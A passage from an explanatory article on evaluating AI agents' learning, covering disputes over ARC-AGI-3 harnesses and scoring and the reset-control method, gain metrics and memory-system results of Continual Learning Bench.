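For example, an agent that completes the first three levels of a five-level game using twice as many actions as a human scores $(1+2+3)\times 0.25/15$, or 10%. A further cap keeps the game score from exceeding the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

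The human baseline has changed since the launch, and an easier baseline can raise a score with no change in the agent. The baseline was originally the second-best of ten players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% at the time. The April version of the paper uses the upper median among the players who completed a level, and reports 0.50% for the same model.

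Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time, or write a program that simulates the game and test moves in it, without lowering its score. This favours harnesses that let the model run code, although the extra work costs money.

Memory matters because a game can take hundreds of moves and the model keeps nothing between calls. If it works out on move 5 that a key rotates an object, that discovery has to be in its context on move 60. Otherwise it must infer the rule again from whatever record it has, or use more actions to rediscover it. ARC Prize's harness for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, kept 175,000 characters of history, enough for at most 42 grids of 4,096 cells. A person needs about 50 actions for level 6 of the game vc33, so the start of the level could drop out of the agent's history before it finished. Any system needs some way of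 carrying information forward to learn such a game, and the dispute was about who should provide it.

### From one official score to two

At the launch, the foundation ruled that official scores would come from models run without a harness on the tester's side. Every model received the same short prompt, which told it that it was playing a game and should try to win. The prompt also said that the model's "entire reply will be carried to the next turn", so its visible text served as its memory. Companies could still run tools behind their own interfaces, which the foundation treated as black boxes.

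The paper gives two reasons for the rule. A harness can contain knowledge of particular games, which the foundation demonstrated by releasing one that replays human moves and scores 100% on the public set. A harness can also contain strategies for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. The foundation did not want to measure "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" such a system. Its human testers had no preparation or tools, and it wanted to test models the same way.

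As evidence, the paper describes harnesses that researchers developed on three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. The foundation then ran the harnesses on the full public set. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 and 0% on BP35. Without a harness, it scored 0% on both. Neither game was among the three used for development, and the paper says the researchers had no access to the rest of the public set at the time, so both games were new to them. The results therefore show that the harness helped greatly with one unseen game and not at all with another. The Decoder nevertheless presented them as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one, and the paper itself concludes that performance on seen games doesn't carry over to unseen ones.

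At first, the low official scores seemed to be the models' fault. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.7 identified one action that rotated a container and another that poured paint, but never combined them to reproduce the target picture. The models also repeatedly treated unfamiliar games as versions of Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban.

On July 29, 2026, OpenAI published another explanation for its own model's results, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. GPT-5.6 Sol produces private reasoning before it replies. The official harness discarded this reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

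OpenAI reran the public games with two general settings of its own interface, one that retained the private reasoning and one that replaced deletion with compaction. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%, so 100% on this benchmark represents a strong player.

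Some coverage then compared scores from different sets. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. But Opus 5's score was official, and official scores come from the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8%.

In reply, Chollet clarified the launch rule. According to The Decoder, he still ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that were available to every customer and had not been developed for ARC-AGI-3. He conceded that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but considered this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

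The foundation applied this distinction to GPT-6 Astra in September. Its *Standard harness* lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to write. Its *Provider Adapter harness* uses the maker's context management, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games at each reasoning-effort setting. Costs are rounded to the nearest $100.

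| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best for each harness, but they come from different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses is 35.9 percentage points at maximum effort and 80.5 at low effort. With the adapter, the model did almost as well without extra reasoning as with the maximum, and every run cost less than its Standard counterpart. Oddly, the Standard score was much higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't average over repeated runs, so chance may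 account for some of the differences.

Many reports of the launch compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that TNW's own coverage had made this comparison without mentioning the harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

Under its *Official Testing Policy*, ARC Prize now reports the two conditions separately and labels them. It leaves extra tools such as code execution off unless a test's configuration declares them. Its *Results* summary page, however, lists 30.16% for Opus 5 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in a single ARC-AGI-3 column, so readers still need to be careful when comparing scores there.

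The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter, which uses the context management built by each model's maker. The ARC Prize summary gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 97.72%, evidently also with the adapter. With the Standard harness, where both models depend on their own notes, Faisal reports that Fable 5.2 led with 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%.

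### A claim of 99.95% for Opus 5

Strands Agents, which publishes open-source software for building agents, reported that Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with its software, compared with the official 30.16%. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, it credited the "minimal harness that developers ship to production every day".

But the two scores come from different games. The Strands run covered 25 games, the size of the public set, while the official test used the semi-private set. It's unclear how much the difference in difficulty matters, because the foundation described the public games as easier in its paper but describes them as harder in its current policy. A more serious problem is that the public games had been available since March, so people could study them while designing a harness, and records of play could enter a model's training data.

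The harness also went beyond the general product. The code in the post loads tools from PRO-LONG, a research harness for long tasks, and builds its own system prompt. A surrounding program writes the current board to one file and adds it to a log of the whole game. The model can search the log, write and run scripts, and put its next moves into another file. If it doesn't write that file, the program sends a reminder with the required format. The post doesn't include the system prompt, so readers need the released code to see how much information about the games it contains.

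*PRO-LONG* (2026) also reports results on the public set, with a limit of 500 actions. Its harness came within 2 to 4 points of the strongest earlier harnesses while using between a quarter and a sixth of their tokens. Together with the Strands run, this is good evidence that a searchable record and the ability to run code help a model solve these games. Measuring how much of the gap between 30.16% and 99.95% comes from the harness would require running Opus 5 on the same set with and without it.

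In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report another near-perfect score, using a harness called Schema in which the model writes each game's rules as a program and checks them against what has happened. They first ran Claude Opus 4.8, then used the stronger Claude Fable 5 to rerun any game where Opus scored below 80, and kept the higher score. The 99% is therefore the result of two models, a harness and a retry rule, and that rule relies on the official score, which an agent at work usually doesn't have.

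### Whose intelligence a custom harness measures

Chollet's worry about human intelligence in the harness is easy to justify in extreme cases. ARC Prize's own "Human Intelligence Harness" replays human moves, so it solves games without learning anything. The foundation's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which collects self-reported results, lists it at 95.3% on the public games. The foundation also adapted OpenClaw, a general agent harness with memory and code execution, and reported a score of only 5.2%.

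Most custom harnesses fall between these extremes, and people disagree about how to classify them. The company Symbolica built Arcgentica, a harness in which a coordinating agent assigns work to other agents. In the Hacker News thread *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, the user lairv passed on Symbolica's claim that the harness wasn't specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and pointed to its prompts.

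Even a harness without game rules can include choices made for the benchmark. Karten's *Continual Harness* compares two harnesses on the public games, both using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither received the rules, the source code or the scoring method. Continual Harness scored 20.54% and a harness based on Hermes scored 8.25%, although Hermes completed more levels (70 against 64). The main difference was efficiency. On the levels it completed, Continual Harness averaged 1.48 times the human number of actions, compared with 15.30 times for Hermes. Routines that the agent wrote and saved during play produced 62% of its actions.

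Karten and colleagues made three changes for ARC-AGI-3. One of them triggers a review of the agent's notes whenever the agent completes a level or loses a game. This relies on the benchmark's format, so Chollet's wording would probably exclude it, even though it doesn't tell the model how to solve anything. The two harnesses also had different stopping rules, which makes it harder to attribute the gap to their design.

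*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes between the model's own abilities, the infrastructure that developers supply and the code that the agent writes while it works. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, the model wrote a maze solver for a game called tu93 and later added programs to handle combat and moving patrols. The harness let the model run code but didn't supply the idea of solving a maze. If a developer had put an identical solver into the harness beforehand, it would have been human help. Testers therefore need to know who wrote each part and when.

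Adding hand-made tools doesn't always improve an agent's score. In its account of an early prize in the 2026 competition, ARC Prize reports that the research company Tufa Labs found such tools hurt its model, a version of Qwen 3.6, and that letting the model improvise worked better.

A direct way to test for hidden knowledge of particular games is to freeze the harness and run it on games its designers have never seen. The competition does this with the fully private set, and Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, as Faisal reports. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agents record confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, and no weights are trained on the test games, although one of the selected submissions used weights trained beforehand on records of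 agents at work. These results show that harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3 can do well on new ARC-AGI-3 games, contrary to the strongest conclusion in the foundation's paper.

They don't show that the same systems would learn other tasks well, which was the foundation's other concern. Testing that requires using the harness in a different field. NVIDIA had used its AVO harness for software engineering before it tried ARC-AGI-3, and it argues that the harness carries over a way of working rather than knowledge of a field. NVIDIA's case would be stronger if an outside tester chose the new field and nobody adjusted the harness for it.

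In *momom2's shortform*, momom2 argues that excluding harnesses is arbitrary, and compares it to forbidding chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step, on the first ARC-AGI benchmark. The foundation partly agrees. It says in its paper that chain of thought began as an outside technique before OpenAI built it into a model, and it expects the best general harness ideas to follow the same path. This is a good reason to study harnesses, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular harness contains general methods or tips for a single test.

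### What a bare interface leaves out

OpenAI complained that the official harness tested its model under conditions customers rarely encounter. OpenAI trains its models with their private reasoning retained, and ChatGPT and Codex also retain it. When that reasoning is removed, a low score may partly measure how well the model works without something it had throughout training.

The comparison with people supports OpenAI on this point. Human testers remembered their thoughts from one move to the next without having to write them down, while a model with the Standard harness keeps only what it puts into its visible reply. Retained reasoning makes the test more like the human one in this respect. This argument doesn't cover harnesses that can run code, because the human testers had no such tool.

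A shared interface may also fail to give models equal conditions. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of connection for OpenAI's model, without features that the interface for Claude already offered. If it had, the official test gave Claude more of its usual memory than it gave OpenAI's model.

But the Standard harness doesn't prevent a model from learning. Astra used its notes to develop a compact shorthand for objects, coordinates and unfinished plans, and Fable 5.2 later reached 81.2% under the same conditions. Choosing what to write down is a useful ability, and some agents depend on it completely. The second version of the database agent could bring only the four facts it had saved on Monday into Tuesday's session. For such an agent, a test that keeps only notes is closer to real use than one that retains reasoning.

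Testers can also read the notes. OpenAI doesn't show what reasoning the adapter preserves, so nobody outside the company can check whether the model carried forward a general rule, a plan for the next ten moves or a harmless mistaken belief. Testing with the adapter better predicts performance for a customer who will use those settings, but a researcher can learn more from the notes about how the model came to play better.

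### A checklist for naming the unit

A complete description covers the system and the conditions under which it was scored. The table lists what to record and, for each item, a case from ARC-AGI-3 in which it mattered.

| Record | Details | Why it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and reasoning effort, for every model used | Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model for the games that went badly |
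| Memory between calls | What survives, how much of it, and what happens at the limit | Two settings took GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% |
| Harness | Version, full prompts, and what its designers knew about the test | Chollet and Symbolica's supporters disagreed about whether Arcgentica was general |
| Tools | Everything the model can run | Astra could write and run a maze solver in PRO-LONG |
| Starting stored state | Empty, or a saved copy that shows who wrote each file and when | One entry on the ARC Prize community list carried trained weights from game to game, and another started with nine skills drawn from competition logs |
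| Tasks | Which set, and who could have seen it beforehand | Strands compared a score on 25 games with one from the semi-private set |
| Scoring | The formula and the version of any human baseline | Opus 4.6 went from 0.25% to 0.50% between versions of the benchmark paper |
| Budget | Limits on actions, time and money, and the actual cost | Continual Harness and Hermes stopped under different rules |
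| Runs | How many, and which of them count | ARC Prize uses a single run, while Schema's makers repeated weak games |
| Tester | Who ran the system and who checked the result | Most scores for custom harnesses come from their makers |

In a test of learning, almost all of these entries should stay the same from the first task to the last. The stored state may change, and so may the weights if the system updates them, but only through the agent's own experience. The tester should switch off any automatic harness updates, and should ask for a dated version of the model if the provider can replace it without changing its name.

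For the database agent, the record might read: "The agent uses the June 1 model version at medium reasoning effort and harness version 2.3. The prompts are attached. The agent has one SQL tool, limited to 15 queries per question, and one notes tool. Only the notes file survives between sessions, and it is empty at the start of the test. The agent answers 40 new questions about the Amazon database, asked once each in a fixed order, and is scored by correct answers and number of queries." Someone who starts the same agent with last month's notes file is testing a different system and should report its score on a separate line.

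## Comparing the agent with a copy that forgets

Suppose the database agent starts with an empty notes file and works through its 40 questions. It runs about eight exploratory queries per question on the first ten and about three on the last ten. It may have learned how the database is organized, or the last ten questions may have been easier. For example, counting the reviews in one product group takes less exploration than comparing prices between two groups.

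A high score is no better evidence of learning than a rising one, because a model that was already good at SQL could answer most of the questions without remembering anything from one to the next. An agent that is learning may also have a flat score if the questions get harder.

A tester can run the same agent on the same 40 questions again, clearing its saved notes before each question. This second run is a *reset control*. If the agent also needs three queries for each of the last ten questions in this run, those questions were easy and the notes made no difference. If it needs seven, the notes saved four queries per question. Both runs use the same model and questions, so neither prior ability nor easy questions can explain a difference between them.

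### What to wipe

A reset returns the agent to its starting state, which need not be empty. If the agent begins the test with a company style guide in its notes, the control should have the style guide too. Before every question, the tester restores a saved copy of the starting state, including the notes, any database of past records, the saved programs and the working folder. The tester also opens a new session to clear the context, and undoes any changes the agent made to the outside world. In the sales-forecasting task, for example, if the tester cleared only the conversation, the control would still have its scripts and fitted models.

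*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that deleting a database does not reset a system that keeps experience in its weights. The tester also has to reload such a system's original weights.

Everything else in the system should stay the same, so doing both runs in the same week is safest. In the control, no question affects another, so the tester can save time by running all 40 at once.

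### A benchmark built for this comparison

Asawa and colleagues designed Continual Learning Bench, released in June 2026, around the reset control. They shorten its name to CL-Bench, which is easily confused with CL-bench, an unrelated benchmark. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page describes 1,899 tasks in which a model must apply new knowledge from a text it has just received, and its *CL-bench Life* page describes a companion benchmark built from everyday messages and fragmented notes. Continual Learning Bench measures learning from a series of earlier problems rather than from a supplied text.

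Each of its tasks is a sequence of problems, which Asawa and colleagues call instances, and each task has to meet three conditions.

- **Room to improve.** Agents must start well below the maximum score, and what they lack must be specific to the task. Otherwise a newer model could do better simply because it knows more. No model learned in training that Electronics prices in this database are in cents.
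- **Hidden structure that the instances share.** Something the agent can discover on one problem must help with later ones, and nobody tells the agent what it is. In the database, the table names and units stay the same from question to question.
- **Feedback.** The agent must be able to find out whether it was right, for example from query results, error messages or failed tests.

Two authors reviewed each task, and then two or three experts in the field checked that it was realistic and that experience should help. Each expert spent an average of 2.14 hours on a round of review. The benchmark has six tasks with 301 instances in total.

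| Task | Instances | What an agent can learn | Reward for one instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database Exploration | 40 questions | How the tables are organized and which units they use | Share of the query budget left after a correct answer |
| Codebase Adaptation | 19 bug reports from two Python projects | Where the relevant code is and how to run the tests | Higher for a working fix in fewer steps, out of 40 |
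| Blind Spectrum Monitoring | 90 radio scans | Which transmitters exist, including those now silent | Overlap between the reported and the true occupied frequencies |
| Cohort Studies | 20 databases from five studies of a fictional disease | Which patient traits predict survival across studies | Improvement over a single average estimate for everyone |
| Exploitable Poker | 120 hands | The fixed strategy of each opponent | Profit, in units of the larger compulsory bet |
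| Sales Prediction | 12 yearly forecasts | How fast sales grow for each kind of product and city | One minus the relative forecasting error |

Cohort Studies fits the feedback condition poorly because the agent never finds out how good its estimates were and can learn only by comparing the studies with one another. The systems showed little learning on this task. The experts judged the task learnable, but the benchmark has no human scores to confirm this. Asawa and colleagues say that the data company Snorkel AI, a project partner, is working on human baselines for some tasks.

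The database task is the one from the Monday and Tuesday example, with its limit of 15 exploratory queries per question. An expert wrote all 40 questions by hand. The agent earns

$$r = 1 - \frac{q}{15}$$

for a correct answer after $q$ queries. A wrong answer earns nothing, and neither does running out of queries.

After question 20, the database changes. Electronics gets a new column with updated prices, but the old price column stays. The dates of Musical Instruments reviews move into separate columns for year and month, and 30% of the old timestamps disappear. Asawa and colleagues explain that the agent is told about the migration and gets feedback when its answers are wrong, but it has to work out which of its earlier discoveries still hold. Monday's note about the Electronics price column would now lead it to outdated prices. The forgetful copy has no such note, so the comparison can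 also show when remembering makes the agent's answers worse.

### Gain and normalized gain

Asawa and colleagues call the run with memory *stateful* and the reset run *stateless*. The *gain* on instance $t$ is the difference between the two rewards:

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{stateful}} - r_t^{\text{stateless}}.$$

On Tuesday's question about verified purchases, the agent with notes needs one query and earns $1 - 1/15$, or 0.93. If the forgetful copy needs three, it earns 0.80, and the gain is 0.13. If the copy answers wrong, it earns nothing, and the gain is 0.93. Much of the gain in the database task comes from wrong answers by the forgetful copy. For the full-history agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stateless reward often fell to zero while the stateful reward stayed above a certain level.

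The subtraction is necessary because an agent can win at poker without learning its opponents' habits from earlier hands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 339.9 units over 120 hands with its full history in the context, and 316.7 with its memory wiped before every hand, a gain of 23.2. GPT-5.4 won 95.8 units with its history and 133.6 without it, a gain of -37.8.

To compare tasks with different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the system's headroom, the distance between its stateless average and the maximum:

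$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\bar r^{\text{stateful}} - \bar r^{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{stateless}}}.$$

Suppose the maximum score is 1. System A averages 0.70 without memory and 0.76 with it, so it gains 0.06 of a possible 0.30, or 20%. System B averages 0.20 without memory and 0.44 with it, so it gains 0.24 of a possible 0.80, or 30%. System A has the higher score, but system B learned more by this measure. Education researchers have used a similar formula to compare physics courses whose students started at different levels.

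The formula treats all progress towards the maximum as equally hard, which may not be true. System B may have picked up a few obvious facts that system A already knew, while system A's last few points may have required insight. Asawa and colleagues accept that a weak system can look good on gain because it has so much left to learn, so they report gain alongside reward and cost.

The normalized gain also depends on the choice of maximum. A perfect score in the database task requires answering every question correctly without any queries. But counting the verified purchases in a table takes at least one query, so the best realistic reward on such questions is 0.93. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, went from an average of 0.205 to 0.551 on this task, a normalized gain of 43.6%. With a maximum of 0.93, the gain would have been about 48%.

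### Full history against memory systems

Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and memory. The simplest kept the full history of the task in the context and cut it only if it exceeded the model's limit. In the notepad version, the model updated its notes at every turn and the harness put them into the next context. Mem0, a memory program, extracted facts at each step and retrieved the ten most relevant. ACE maintained a playbook of advice and updated it after each instance. Claude Code kept one continuous conversation per task and compacted it when it grew too long.

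The table gives averages over the six tasks with 95% confidence intervals. Cost is for one stateful pass through all of them.

| Memory | Model | Normalized reward | Normalized gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% ± 4.1 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% ± 7.1 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
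| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% ± 6.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2% ± 4.4 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $49.60 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0% ± 4.7 | 16.4% ± 3.8 | $7.60 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% ± 3.3 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% ± 2.7 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% ± 5.7 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history outperforms systems built to manage memory. This is clearest for ACE, which cost more than three times as much as GPT-5.4 with its full history and had less than half the gain. It is much less clear for Mem0, which used the same model at almost the same cost and had a gain of 20.2%, compared with 20.1% for the full history. Mem0's reward was five points lower, but the intervals overlap widely.

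In their talk, Asawa and colleagues suggest that one reason extra memory management might hurt is that an agent that has written a belief into a file may rely on the file and have a harder time revising the belief when new information arrives. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, describes an experiment in which memory also did harm. A model repeatedly condensed its own notes, which were helpful at first, but eventually the agent did worse than it would have with no memory.

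### Why reward and gain can disagree

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad came tenth of the twelve systems by reward, even though its gain was more than twice that of GPT-5.4 with a notepad. The two measures have different baselines. Normalized gain compares each system with its own forgetful copy. Normalized reward compares every system with the same reference, the stateless score of GPT-5.4 in the full-history harness:

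$$\text{normalized reward} = \frac{\bar r^{\text{stateful}} - \bar r^{\text{reference}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{reference}}}.$$

This is why GPT-5.4 with its full history has the same figure in both columns, since the reference is its own forgetful copy.

The task totals published by Asawa and colleagues make it possible to work out where the notepad's low reward came from.

| Task | Full history, Sonnet 4.6: reward | Full history, Sonnet 4.6: gain | Notepad, Sonnet 4.6: reward | Notepad, Sonnet 4.6: gain |
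|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales Prediction | 69.0% | 70.9% | 69.9% | 75.0% |
| Blind Spectrum Monitoring | 24.0% | 24.0% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| Database Exploration | 27.5% | 25.3% | 15.9% | 11.2% |
| Codebase Adaptation | 3.2% | 22.6% | −7.2% | 8.0% |
| Exploitable Poker | 20.5% | 2.8% | −1.8% | −24.5% |
| Cohort Studies | −10.3% | 6.9% | −79.2% | 16.5% |
| Average | 22.3% | 25.4% | 3.5% | 18.2% |

Most of the difference in reward comes from Cohort Studies. The notepad agent's survival estimates on this task were worse than using a single average for every patient, but its forgetful copy's estimates were worse still, so the agent had a respectable gain despite a very poor reward. Without this task, the agent's average reward would be 20.0% instead of 3.5%.

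Sales Prediction has the largest effect in the other direction, accounting for almost half of the full-history agent's total gain and more than two thirds of the notepad agent's. An overall figure of 25.4% therefore doesn't mean that an agent will capture a quarter of its headroom on a new kind of task. A buyer who wants an agent for databases would learn more from the database row, or from Claude Code's 43.6% on that task.

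### How certain the figures are

The intervals in the results leave out part of the uncertainty because Asawa and colleagues ran each stateless control only once. They ran most stateful systems five times, shuffling the instances within each stage where the task allowed it. The order of the instances can't affect the control, but the model still samples its answers, so a second control run could give a different score.

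If the runs are independent, the variance of the average gain is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{stateful}}^2}{n_{\text{stateful}}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{stateless}}^2}{n_{\text{stateless}}},$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance between runs and each $n$ is the number of runs. The published intervals include only the first term. If a control run varies as much as a stateful run, then five stateful runs and one control give a variance of $1.2\sigma^2$ instead of $0.2\sigma^2$. The correct interval would be about 2.4 times as wide, and the ±3.6 for Sonnet with its full history would become almost ±9. With five control runs, it would be only 1.4 times as wide as published. The control probably varies less than this on some tasks, but a single run can't establish how much.

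The published intervals for the gains of Claude Code, Mem0 and the full-history agents with Sonnet and GPT-5.4 all overlap, so they don't show which of these leading systems gained the most. ACE's gain is clearly lower than that of the full-history agent with Sonnet, but the two also use different models. Codex has no interval because Asawa and colleagues could not afford to repeat most of its runs.

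The figures have also changed since publication. In late November 2026, the leaderboard maintained by Asawa and colleagues listed a reward of 13.2% for Sonnet with a notepad, up from 3.5%, but the same gain as before. The gain for GPT-5.4 with a notepad had doubled from 7.8% to 15.6%. Anyone quoting these results should therefore say which version they come from.

The sequences are also short. The longest has 120 instances, and most of the histories fit in the context. If an agent works for a company for a year, its history will eventually exceed any context limit, and rereading a long history on every call is expensive. Memory systems are mainly meant for such long histories, so the benchmark may underrate them. The benchmark also includes no system that updates its weights.

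### Newer models and other designs

The November leaderboard still listed the original twelve systems. The newest model among them was Opus 4.7, from April, so the leaderboard can't show how well the strongest current models learn.

*Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (Huang and Ma, 2026) tests new systems on the same six tasks. Its memory system, RIKA, is stricter about what it keeps. After every five instances (four in the sales task), RIKA extracts claims from the agent's work. It immediately adds any claim that the environment has directly confirmed, such as the name of a column, to the agent's notes. It adds a broader rule only once the supporting cases outnumber the opposing ones by three.

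RIKA had a higher average reward than keeping the full history with all four models tested. It reached 23.2% ± 2.9 with GPT-5.4, compared with 18.3% ± 2.1 for the full history, and 14.1% ± 3.1 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 7.4% ± 2.2. ACE also beat the full history with one of the models, MiniMax-M3. These are the developers' own results, and RIKA came first in only 14 of the 24 combinations of task and model, but they are good evidence against a general rule that keeping everything works best.

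*Continual Learning Exam* tested more recent models on 120 professional tasks. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, completing 47.67% of the levels, while GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex completed 33.17%. The benchmark's headline gain comes from a different comparison, between agents that can submit their work only once and agents that receive feedback after a failure and can try again. The agents that could try again completed more levels, by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and harness.

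The agents kept their memories from one task to the next in both conditions, so the 5.3 points measure the value of feedback and a second attempt. An agent that forgot everything between levels might benefit just as much. The benchmark lets a tester start an agent at any level with the necessary files supplied. A tester could use this to build a reset control, comparing an agent that reaches level 4 with its own experience to one that starts there with only the files.

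*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), a test for agents that act in a physical or simulated world, includes a condition without experience. Some agents attempt an advanced task directly, while others first practise on two related basic tasks. The comparison covers GPT-5.6 Terra and Qwen3.8-Flash, each in four harnesses. It measures the benefit of brief practice, whereas Continual Learning Bench can track how the benefit changes over dozens of instances.

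### When the control is at a disadvantage

A reset control is fair only if wiping the memory removes experience and nothing else. It may be unfair when developers have built the harness around memory. The harness may fill part of each context with instructions for keeping notes, and the model may waste effort looking for notes that no longer exist. The reset copy would then do worse than an ordinary agent without memory, and the comparison would overstate how much the agent gains from experience.

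The results of Asawa and colleagues may include an example. In Sales Prediction, Sonnet 4.6 earned almost the same total reward with a notepad as with its full history, 10.07 and 10.02. But after resets it earned 4.28 in the notepad harness and 5.18 in the full-history harness, so the notepad's larger gain on this task comes almost entirely from its weaker control. In Cohort Studies the two controls were even further apart, at −1.58 and 0.58. The sample prompt for that task tells the agent to use its notes from earlier studies. If the forgetful copy received the same instruction, it was told to use notes it didn't have. Chance could also explain part of these differences, since each control ran only once.

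The problem doesn't arise in Blind Spectrum Monitoring, where all twelve controls scored about 19.8 out of 90, regardless of model or harness. A single scan contains only the transmitters active at that moment, so no agent without memory can do much better.

Huang and Ma avoid handicapped controls by comparing every memory system with the same plain agent, the full-history harness with its history wiped. Their scores for existing systems with GPT-5.4 match the original scores on five of the six tasks, which suggests that both papers use the same runs. We can therefore see how much the choice of control matters. The table gives the average reward per bug report in Codebase Adaptation with GPT-5.4.

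| | ACE | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| With experience | 0.609 | 0.584 |
| Same system after resets | 0.526 | 0.428 |
| Plain agent without memory | 0.498 | 0.498 |
| Gain over its own reset control | 0.083 | 0.157 |
| Gain over the plain agent | 0.111 | 0.086 |

Mem0 learned almost twice as much as ACE according to their own reset controls, but ACE comes out ahead when the plain agent is the baseline. The two comparisons answer different questions. A system's own control measures what experience adds to that system. The plain agent measures whether the whole memory system is worth having, including any advantage or disadvantage that has nothing to do with experience. Write $S$ for the score with experience, $R$ for the same system after resets and $P$ for the plain agent. Then

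$$S - P = (S - R) + (R - P).$$

For Mem0, experience added 0.157, but the system had started 0.070 below the plain agent. ACE had started 0.028 above it.

A tester can report all three scores. For the database agent, the tester would run the 40 questions with the notes file kept, with the notes file wiped before each question, and in a simple harness that never mentions notes. Five runs of each come to 600 questions. Suppose the average rewards are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.70. The notes improve this agent's score by 0.20, but half of that only makes up for the 0.10 by which its harness trails the simple one when the notes are wiped. A company choosing between the two harnesses should expect the one with notes to score 0.10 higher.

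## Telling a remembered answer from a skill

A gain over a reset control shows that an agent carried something useful from one task to the next, but not what it carried. In the last example, notes raised the database agent's average reward from 0.60 to 0.80. Suppose the tester had instead asked ten questions four times each and given the reset copy a cache that saved the correct answer after each question's first appearance. The copy would average 0.60 on the ten first appearances and 1.00 on the 30 repeats, or 0.90 overall. Its gain would be 0.30, compared with 0.20 from the notes, although the cache contains nothing about how the database is organized.

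When a task repeats exactly, looking up the saved answer and working it out again produce the same output. A tester can distinguish them by changing the task so that the saved answer is no longer correct. Monday's question was about verified purchases of Electronics products costing more than $100. A fresh instance could ask the same question about Musical Instruments products under $30. The number saved on Monday would be wrong, but knowing what the column vrf means would still help. Yes-or-no questions work poorly here because a saved answer has a good chance of being correct by accident.

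A held-out task on a hospital's database is a stricter test. The database has no column called vrf and no product groups, so only something more general could help, such as a habit of checking units before filtering by price.

| What the agent kept | Same question again | Fresh instance | Held-out task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | Better | No better | No better |
| Facts or a rule for this kind of task | Better | Better | Usually no better |
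| A better way of tackling new tasks | Better | Better | Better |

### Puzzles that return with new inputs

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) presents a benchmark that includes both kinds of test. Its main puzzles come from ARC-AGI-1, the first of François Chollet's ARC benchmarks. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns an input grid of coloured cells into an output grid. For example, one rule tiles the output with copies of the input, one for each coloured cell. Re-ARC, an existing set of programs, can generate new inputs and their correct outputs for a rule, so a puzzle can return many times without its answer repeating.

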